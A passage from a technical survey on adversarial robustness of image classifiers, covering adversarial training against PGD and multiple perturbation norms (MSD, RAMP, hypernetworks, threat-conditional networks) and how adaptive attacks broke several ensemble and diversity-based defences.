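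This changes how to read the low transfer rates of 2017. Testing these adversarially trained networks only with ordinary sources would have given an accuracy of 48%, but the same attack from another source lowers it to 13%. This also helps explain why Dong's team did better against adversarially trained networks when its sources included similar networks. However, Awad and colleagues used a large budget of 16 for transfer, compared with at most 5 when they measured direct robustness to MIG. Their transfer results therefore don't show how much of the advantage would remain at the smaller perturbations for which defenders usually claim robustness.

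## Training one network against one attack or several, from 2017

Adversarial training uses one attack, usually PGD, and the defender hopes that the network will also resist other attacks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based (first-order) attack would do much better than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should also resist the others. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, a use of "universal" unrelated to universal perturbations.

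### Testing the claim about PGD

PGD reached very similar final losses from different random starts, but the perturbations it found were about as far apart as random points within the budget, with angles close to 90° between them. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate against this attack, compared with 45.8% against PGD on the cross-entropy.

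The claim also depends on the size of the network. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training worked well on them.

The best evidence on momentum attacks comes from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They ran MI-FGSM and two implementations of PGD, their own and one from the Foolbox library, on twelve adversarially trained networks. MI-FGSM never beat the stronger of the two PGD attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with ℓ∞ PGD, accuracy was 50.3% under their own PGD and 52.7% under MI-FGSM.

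However, neither PGD implementation was always the stronger one. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks, accuracy was 48.4% under the study's own ℓ∞ PGD, 30.4% under MI-FGSM and 28.5% under Foolbox's PGD. Comparing MI-FGSM with only the first PGD would have suggested that momentum made a large difference. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still presents PGD as a reliable approximation to the worst gradient attack, but notes that momentum can make iterative attacks more effective.

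Changing an attack's loss matters more than adding momentum. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 43.1% under 20 steps of PGD and 31.3% under Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. The conjecture concerns how high PGD can push one particular loss, so an attack that maximises a different loss can do better without contradicting it. But these results do contradict the practical conclusion that resisting PGD is enough.

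The claim fails most clearly in other norms. Mądry and colleagues had tested their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with ℓ2 PGD and reported that it also resisted ℓ2 perturbations. Maini and colleagues trained a network of the same design and attacked it at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. Its accuracy was 68.8% under ℓ2 PGD but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. All their ℓ2 attacks together reduced accuracy to 13.6%.

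The network's first layer helps explain the gap. Many of its filters had a single large weight, so they acted as thresholds on individual pixels. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a threshold at 0.5 removes changes of up to 0.3. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels across the threshold, but the output is flat on either side, so the gradient doesn't help find these changes.

### Ensemble adversarial training

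Kurakin and colleagues had trained an ImageNet network on one-step perturbations, and it learned to resist only one-step attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why. One-step training minimises

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{one-step}}(\theta),\, y)\big]$$

The perturbation depends on the weights θ, so training can lower this loss in two ways. It can make the network robust, or it can make the loss surface so curved near each image that a single gradient step produces a harmless perturbation.

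The second happened to Kurakin's Inception v3. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, but they had not vanished. Their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

Tramèr and colleagues got around this by taking a small random step before the gradient step. At a total ℓ∞ budget of 16/256, this lowered the network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%, compared with 41.7% for two gradient steps. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary Inception v4 also beat the direct one-step attack, leaving accuracy at 63.7%, and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a common sign of gradient masking.

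Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the perturbations from other networks, whose weights stay fixed:

1. For each batch, choose a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
2. Compute one-step perturbations on that source and use them to replace half of the images in the batch.
3. Update the weights on the mixture of clean and perturbed images.

Training can't weaken the perturbations from the fixed networks, because it doesn't change those networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the lowest accuracy over 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

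| Network and training | Clean | One-step, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3, one-step | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| Inception v3, ensemble of two | 76.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble of three | 75.8 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
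| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble of two | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

A third fixed network added little, which suggests that generating the perturbations on a network other than the one being trained matters more than their variety. The method offered no real protection against white-box attackers, who could still use several steps or a random start.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a network that resists the transferred attacks used in training has bounded error on a new attack if that attack is not much stronger on average. None of the 20 attacks used momentum, but later in 2017 Dong and colleagues tested all three ensemble-trained networks against MI-FGSM, a momentum attack. Success rates were low when the attack was crafted on a single ordinary network, but reached about 40% when the source networks included the other two ensemble-trained ones. The three networks then became standard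 targets. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) attacks all three and uses momentum in both its baselines and its own method.

In the NIPS 2017 competition, the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the first development round, with a score of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most of the top final defences built on it. One of them, which randomly altered each image before classifying it, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, while the overall winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

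### Thirty-two attacks of five types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested how far training against one kind of change helps against another. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked each with five types of perturbation, in six or seven sizes each:

- Perturbations limited in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm.
- JPEG perturbations, which limit the change to each of the numbers that JPEG compression uses to represent a picture.
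- Elastic deformations, which shift pixels along a smooth field, as if the picture were printed on rubber.

All the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. During training, Kang and colleagues drew a new budget between zero and a maximum for each batch.

Robustness to elastic deformation transferred poorly. Training against larger deformations generally improved accuracy against large deformations but reduced it against all other types of perturbation. The conflict is therefore between types, and changing the budgets would not remove it.

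Training against ℓ2 attacks worked slightly better overall than training against ℓ∞ attacks. It gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else. This held for five pairs of budgets, from 300 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞ up to 4,800 and 16. The two budgets in each pair are comparable in size, since these images have 150,528 colour values and changing each by 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 388.

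Kang and colleagues warn that the range of attack sizes can determine the result. They recommend that training a network on the smallest size should barely reduce its accuracy, and that the largest should do serious damage or confuse people. When they deliberately chose unequal ranges, ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were. They were also not confident that their elastic attack found the worst deformations, even with 100 steps.

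### Why the norms conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks in a simple model of the data. In this model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, one strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with high probability, and each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant α.

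With $d = 10{,}000$ and α = 2, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.02, but for $y = +1$ their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore gives the right label about 98% of the time. Two attacks affect the two kinds of feature very differently:

| Attack | Effect on the strong feature | Effect on the sum of the weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 | Changes 1 to 0.96 | Changes its mean from 200 to −200 |
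| ℓ1 budget of 2 | Changes 1 to −1 | Changes its mean from 200 to 198 |

A classifier that uses the strong feature withstands the ℓ∞ attack but fails under the ℓ1 attack, and one that uses the weak features does the opposite. The theorem shows that for any classifier, at budgets of $2\eta$ in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1, the average of the two error rates is at least 50%, the same error rate as always giving one label. A similar result holds for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

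Real images are much more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such models do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The conflict was milder in their experiments, where training against several perturbation types usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each type alone.

They also considered an attacker who mixes attack types, for example by using half of the ℓ∞ budget and half of the ℓ1 budget on the same image. A linear classifier that is robust to each norm's attacks is also robust to such mixtures, and their CIFAR-10 networks behaved in much the same way. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations, however, made a stronger attack.

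### Worst-case, average and multi steepest descent

Let $S$ be the set of norms and $\varepsilon_p$ the budget for norm $p$. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training objectives. The worst-case version trains on whichever attack gives the highest loss for each image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{p\in S}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} J(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

The average version trains on all of them:

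$$\min_\theta \sum_i \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} J(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

If ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on an image give losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, the worst-case version trains only on the ℓ1 perturbation. The average version weights all three equally, giving a loss of 1.0.

Both versions run a separate PGD attack for each norm. Multi steepest descent (MSD), proposed by Maini and colleagues, has the same goal as the worst-case version but runs a single attack that chooses among the norms at every step:

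$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big) \;\text{ for each } p\in S, \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} J(\theta,\, x+\delta_p^{(t+1)},\, y)$$

Here $v_p$ is the step that raises the loss fastest for its length in norm $p$, and $\Pi_p$ projects back into that norm's budget. With two pixels, a gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of 1, the ℓ∞ step is (1, 1), the ℓ2 step is (0.6, 0.8) and the ℓ1 step is (0, 1). MSD tries all three, keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there. An attack can therefore start with ℓ∞ steps and finish with ℓ1 steps, whereas separate attacks each use one norm throughout. In practice, the ℓ1 step changes between 5 and 20 values at once, because changing one at a time is too slow.

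Maini and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 images with about 15 attacks, most of them with ten random restarts. The last column of each table counts an image only if the network withstands every attack on it. On MNIST, the budgets were 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2.0 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1 | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
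| ℓ2 only | 99.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 99.3 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst-case | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Average | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

On CIFAR-10, they were 0.03, 0.5 and 12:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
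| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst-case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Gradient masking affected several of these networks. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ1 attacks kept 69.1% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but 8.4% under the pointwise attack, which uses no gradients. On MNIST, the network trained with the average method kept 66.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD and 45.4% under the pointwise attack. The MSD network kept about 70% under both.

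MSD was also easier to tune on MNIST. About 40% of its settings gave more than 50% accuracy against a set of four attacks, while only 10% of the worst-case settings gave more than 40%. Maini and colleagues had to train the worst-case and average versions with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 to get the best CIFAR-10 results from them, although they tested at 0.5.

Scores also depend on the strength of the test. Maini and colleagues' MSD network for MNIST scored 58.4% under their own evaluation and 65.2% when they imitated that of Tramèr and Boneh, which had fewer attacks and no restarts.

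Later comparisons on CIFAR-10 found a much smaller advantage for MSD. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, quote AutoAttack results on the same small network of 44.0% for worst-case training, 43.9% for MSD and 40.1% for average training. Both MSD and worst-case training still beat average training, but MSD's 12-point lead over worst-case training had disappeared, so that lead may have come largely from the tuning.

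### RAMP

Jiang and Singh took a network that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks and trained it for one more pass through the data with ℓ1 perturbations. The network lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness. Their method, RAMP, tries to prevent this loss.

RAMP concentrates on the two norms whose attacks are hardest to resist. To find them, Jiang and Singh train one network per norm, test each against attacks in that norm, and pick the two norms with the lowest accuracy. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

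For each image, RAMP computes both perturbations and compares the resulting probabilities, $p_\infty$ and $p_1$. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{correct}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty^{(i)} \,\|\, p_1^{(i)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the worst-case loss over the two norms, and λ is a loss weight. The second sum covers only the $n$ images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from dogs gives a picture of a cat a 0.8 probability of being a cat under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.4 under the ℓ1 attack. The extra term is 0.33, and would be zero if the two probabilities were equal. Jiang and Singh call this "logit pairing", though the formula compares probabilities.

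RAMP's other part, gradient projection, borrows from ordinary training to protect clean accuracy. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on perturbed ones. For each layer, let $g_n$ and $g_a$ be the resulting changes in the weights. RAMP computes the cosine of the angle between them and discards $g_n$ if the cosine is negative or zero. Otherwise it updates the layer by

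$$\beta \cos(g_n, g_a)\, g_n + (1-\beta)\, g_a$$

With β = 0.5, changes of (2, 0) from clean training and (1, 1) from adversarial training, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71, combine to about (1.21, 0.5). In training against ℓ∞ attacks alone, combining changes this way raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%.

When training from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP gained little over older methods. With λ = 5, it scored 44.6% against all three norms, compared with 44.0% for worst-case training. The spreads over five runs were 0.6 and 0.7 points. With λ = 2, RAMP matched worst-case training's 44.0% and had higher clean accuracy, at 82.1% compared with 80.4%.

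The gains looked larger when Jiang and Singh fine-tuned networks already robust to ℓ∞ attacks. On one large CIFAR-10 network, RAMP's accuracy against all three norms was 52.7%, compared with 47.9% for E-AT, an earlier method that trains on one randomly chosen norm at a time. On an ImageNet transformer, RAMP reached 29.1% and E-AT 23.4%, though RAMP's clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. RAMP's loss includes the worst-case loss, which may account for much of this lead. Two fine-tuning experiments also tested plain worst-case training, which scored 60.0% in one and 36.6% in the other, compared with 60.1% and 36.9% for RAMP.

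### Generated weights for each norm

If one set of weights can't resist attacks under every norm, a defender can train a separate network for each. *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does this without storing three full networks by using hypernetworks, small networks that output the weights of a larger one.

Each norm has its own hypernetwork, made of two linear layers, which generates the weights of a classifier. It turns a short learned vector, which identifies part of a classifier layer, into a block of 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 weights. Larger layers combine several blocks. Training runs PGD for that norm against the generated classifier but updates only the hypernetwork and its input vectors. To classify an image, the system runs all three generated classifiers and uses the most confident prediction, measured by lowest entropy.

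For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three hypernetworks have 4.9 million parameters in total, compared with 23.5 million for one ordinary network and 70.6 million for three.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 82.54 | 39.74 | 62.46 | 56.10 |
| MSD | 79.08 | 42.01 | 60.89 | 53.48 |
| Hypernetworks | 82.28 | 40.33 | 60.28 | 68.13 |

The method does much better against ℓ1 attacks and about as well against the others. On the paper's worst-case score, it gets 40.78% to MSD's 42.22%. Both scores are slightly too high to be true accuracies against all attacks, since they exceed the same networks' accuracies against ℓ∞ attacks alone. Gong and colleagues emphasise a "trade-off accuracy" of 58.02%, compared with 54.97% for MSD. Their figures show that this is the mean of clean accuracy, accuracy against each of the three norms, the worst-case score and the average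 score, so it does not measure resistance to an attacker who can choose the norm.

Choosing the most confident answer is also risky. When Gong and colleagues added a fourth hypernetwork, trained only on clean images, clean accuracy rose to 90.18% but accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell to zero, probably because the new network was so confident in its wrong answers that the system kept choosing them. An attacker who knows the rule only needs to make one network confidently wrong.

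### One network for many budgets

Even within one norm, a network is most robust near the budget it was trained on. In September 2026, Hou and Liu trained five CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at different ℓ∞ budgets and tested each network at all five budgets with 20-step PGD. Budgets are in units of 1/255, and the highest accuracy in each column is in bold.

| Training budget | Tested at 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
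|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09** | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 93.09 | **86.80** | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2 | 91.11 | 85.81 | **79.28** | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | **65.71** | **43.10** |

The best network is nearly always the one trained at the test budget. The exception is at a budget of 4, where another network does better by only 0.2 points. A mismatch lowers accuracy more when the attack exceeds the training budget than when it stays below it. The network trained at 8 loses 11 points of clean accuracy, while the one trained at 1 scores over 22 points below the best network at a budget of 8.

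Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network (TCN) replaces the five networks with one that takes the budget as a second input. Most of its weights are the same at every budget. After certain layers, a small extra network adjusts the features $F(x)$:

$$\big(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)\big)\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

Here ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own factor. The extra network computes Γ and B from sines and cosines of multiples of ε, which let it represent a more complicated dependence on the budget than ε alone would. Training draws a random budget for each attack, and zero, which leaves the image clean, is drawn more often than any other value. The method adds 4.6% to the number of parameters.

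Under PGD, TCN slightly outperforms the network trained for each nonzero budget. AutoAttack gives a different picture:

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained at the test budget, PGD | 86.80 | 79.28 | 65.51 | 43.10 |
| TCN, PGD | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
| Network trained at the test budget, AutoAttack | 83.65 | 75.03 | 56.07 | 31.29 |
| TCN, AutoAttack | 84.25 | 73.92 | 54.66 | 25.28 |

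Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or beats the best single-budget network under all three of their attacks, but their figures contradict this at budgets of 2 and above. On a wider network at a budget of 8, TCN leads by 1.5 points under PGD but trails by 13 under AutoAttack. Part of its advantage under PGD therefore seems to come from being harder for PGD to attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the wider TCN trails even under PGD, by 21.8% to 39.6% at a budget of 8.

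TCN also needs the attack budget as an input, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. A defender could always enter 8/255, but clean accuracy then falls from 93.85% to 87.44%, about the same as for an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen budgets. Under PGD, TCN still does better than that network at larger budgets, with 45.2% accuracy against 39.2% at 8/255. Setting the input too low is worse, since an input of zero gives only 11.7% accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

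### Universal and saliency-map attacks

None of these works reports results for universal perturbations or JSMA in its main experiments. Jiang and Singh claim "universal robustness", but they use the term to mean accuracy on image corruptions and on attacks not used in training.

For universal perturbations, the omission matters less, because resistance to per-image attacks carries over to universal ones at the same budget.

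Saliency-map attacks are less well covered, because ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets don't allow big changes to many pixels. An ℓ1 budget comes closer to allowing them. On MNIST, an ℓ1 budget of 10, which Maini and colleagues used, allows any change to ten pixels, but JSMA changed about 32 on average, most of them from black to white. Maini and colleagues did test two gradient-free attacks that change few pixels, the pointwise attack and salt-and-pepper noise, within that budget.

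Jiang and Singh tested networks against an ℓ0 attack on CIFAR-10. The network trained only on ℓ1 perturbations kept 79.0% accuracy, while those trained with RAMP and on ℓ∞ perturbations each kept 55.5%. RAMP had the highest combined score of the three on six unfamiliar attacks, at 26.1%, compared with 19.1% for ℓ∞ training and 12.8% for ℓ1 training.

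## Defences made of several components, from 2017

The three generated classifiers of Gong and colleagues are already a combined defence, in which the most confident one gives the answer. Other designs average several networks or let them vote, pick one at random for each image, use a gate to favour the right specialist, or put a denoiser in front of the classifier. Their designers hope a perturbation that defeats one component will fail against another.

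An attacker needs only one perturbation that gets past the whole system. Many published tests compute the perturbation on a single component, usually the bare classifier, and then report how well the full system withstands it. These results measure resistance to transferred attacks, and several fell sharply when someone attacked the whole system.

### Filters and detectors

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each, using Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, and measured how much larger the perturbation had to be.

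The first was feature squeezing, designed to work against both dense and sparse attacks. It makes two squeezed copies of the image. One has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other is passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and so removes large changes to a few pixels. The classifier then processes the original and both copies, and the system rejects the image if the resulting probabilities differ too much. Its designers reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed by FGSM and JSMA.

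The adaptive attack used gradients from the original and smoothed versions of each image. It left the colour-reduced version out of this calculation because rounding destroys the gradient, but it kept only images that passed the complete test. It succeeded on every image. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
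| Median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination took a perturbation only 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took a smaller one. This is odd, because an image that passes the detector gets similar probabilities for all versions of the image, so it usually fools the classifier after colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone had no gradient to follow through the rounding and relied on random restarts, so it probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

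The second combination used 21 classifiers for MNIST. One covered all ten digits, and each of the others covered either a subset of digits that attacks tend to confuse or the remaining digits. To attack this combination, Warren He and colleagues added up the losses of every classifier that covered the target digit. For every image, they found a perturbation that made all of these classifiers give the same wrong answer. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 2.50, 81% more than for a single network.

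The third defence combined three existing detectors not designed to work together, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. This raised the average perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18. One of the detectors added very little, because images made to evade either of the other two also evaded it at least 92% of the time.

All three combinations therefore made attacks somewhat harder. He et al. still judged the perturbations small, but they set no limit on perturbation size, so their results don't provide a robust accuracy to compare with later work.

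### Averaged and voting networks

An ensemble can average its members' probabilities, average their logits or take a majority vote, and the choice can change the predicted label. In this invented example, three networks classify a perturbed picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog".

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.38, so dog |
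| Cat's logit minus dog's | 0.20 | 0.20 | −2.94 | −0.85, so dog |
| Vote | Cat | Cat | Dog | Cat |

With either kind of averaging, one confidently wrong network can outweigh two that are right. When the ensemble averages logits, networks with larger logits also count for more, which is why MixedNUTS, described in the next section, adjusts them. Voting limits each network's influence, but a vote changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to use a smoother substitute.

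EMPIR takes a vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions, one of them with only two bits per weight. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen published defences in 2020, attacked it by averaging the three sets of probabilities and running 100 steps of PGD on the result. An average can give a different result from a vote, and they expected to need a better attack, but this one reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. EMPIR's original evaluation had reported 13.5% at a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large.

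Another of the thirteen defences used error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, each network predicts one digit of the codeword, and the system picks the class with the nearest codeword, so a few wrong digits should not change the chosen class. The designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture the same grey. They took the fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the results as a sign of gradient masking, because accuracy at 0.5 should have been close to chance.

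They found the likely cause in the code, which applied a numerically unstable sequence of a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and using Carlini and Wagner's margin loss brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts.

### Training for diversity

Networks trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, which an attacker can exploit to fool a whole ensemble. Several defences therefore add a loss term that encourages the members to differ. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from 2019, favours ensembles whose average prediction is uncertain and whose members assign different probabilities to the wrong classes.

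ADP's designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues kept the network and the budget and improved only the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same, repeated | 0% |

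Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a misclassified picture far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The original evaluation had used I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, each with ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues warn that these three attacks are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. Surviving a momentum attack as well as PGD is therefore weak additional evidence that a defence is robust.

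Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, try to make the members sensitive to different parts of a picture. For each member $m$, let $s_m$ be the saliency map, the derivative of its output for the true class with respect to the pixels. They minimise

$$\sum_m J_m + \lambda \log \sum_{m<l} \exp\big(\cos(s_m, s_l)\big)$$

where $J_m$ is the member's cross-entropy and λ is a loss weight, set to 1. With three members, the second sum's logarithm is 2.10 if all the maps point the same way and 1.10 if they are perpendicular.

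The next table gives accuracy under white-box attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. DVERGE, an earlier method, trains each ensemble member on perturbations made for the others.

| Ensemble of three | MNIST, momentum | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, momentum | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| DVERGE | 20.6 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Saliency diversity | 43.8 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
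| Saliency diversity and DVERGE | 71.0 | 54.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 |

The CIFAR-10 budget is nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so the low scores there are expected. The MNIST gains are large, but these attacks used ten steps of size ε/10, the same setting that had made ADP look strong.

In the same paper, a black-box attack beat a white-box one, which is a familiar sign of gradient masking. On MNIST, the ensemble with saliency diversity was 70.7% accurate under white-box FGSM but only 38.6% accurate when the FGSM perturbations came from a separate ensemble. The white-box attack was stronger against the plain ensemble, which was 20.3% accurate under it and 32.2% accurate under the black-box attack. Although the method is named for saliency, Bogun and colleagues did not test it against JSMA, the saliency-map attack.

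They also combined diversity with adversarial training:

1. Train three separate ensembles of the same design and fix their weights.
2. Run ten steps of PGD on them, with a budget of 0.1, to make training images.
3. Train the new ensemble on these images, with the diversity term in the loss.

On MNIST, this helped against white-box PGD for every diversity method tested, and helped most for saliency diversity. However, the training perturbations come from fixed networks, as in the ensemble adversarial training of 2017. The ensemble never trains on perturbations aimed at its own current weights.

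### Negative correlation

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, work with the gradient of each member's loss. Let $c_i$ be the cosine between member $i$'s gradient and the average gradient, $n_i$ the length of its gradient, and $\bar n$ the average length. Each member adds two terms to the training loss:

$$\lambda_{\cos}\, c_i \sum_{j\neq i} c_j \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{norm}}\, \frac{n_i-\bar n}{\bar n} \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{n_j-\bar n}{\bar n}$$

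Both λs are loss weights. For three members, the first product of cosines is 2 if their gradients are identical and 0.67 if the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, so the term favours members whose gradients point in different directions.

The second term is supposed to balance the lengths, so that no member with an especially large gradient becomes an easy target. As written, it does the opposite. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the sum over the other members is always minus member $i$'s own deviation, and the term equals

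$$-\lambda_{\mathrm{norm}}\Big(\frac{n_i-\bar n}{\bar n}\Big)^2$$

This is highest when all the lengths are equal, so minimising it drives them apart.

With three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the method achieved 30.0% accuracy under MI-FGSM at a budget of 0.03, compared with 20.7% for a plain ensemble, but clean accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy under MI-FGSM from 63.1% to 68.8% at a budget of 0.1 but lowered it from 47.6% to 44.1% at 0.3.

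Luo and colleagues had the attacks maximise the average loss of the ensemble's members. Dong's comparison of ways to attack several networks suggests that this choice is weak, because most of the gradient comes from members that are already wrong. An attack that targets the ensemble's final prediction might do better.

### Reweighting the members during an attack

Yu, Gao and Xu built such an attack in *MORA* (2022). They argue that ordinary attacks overestimate the robustness of diverse ensembles because averaging softmax probabilities can hide the gradient, and because training for diversity makes the members' gradients point in different directions, so they partly cancel when added.

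The attacker can succeed without fooling most of the members. In the cat example, the averaged ensemble is already wrong while two of its three networks are right, so further work on those two would be wasted. At every step, MORA weights each member by how easy it is to attack, which it estimates from how strongly the ensemble's output depends on that member's output. MORA also uses momentum, a schedule of step sizes and several target labels.

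Yu and colleagues used the MORA attack to test ADP, DVERGE and two other diversity defences, combining each ensemble's members by probabilities, logits or votes. For most of the ensembles, accuracy was at or near 0% within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, both below the usual 8/255. MORA needed far fewer steps than competing attacks, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

The four defences did not include saliency diversity or negative correlation. These two methods also rely on pushing gradients apart, so their gains cannot count as robustness until they have been tested with MORA.

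### One network as its own ensemble

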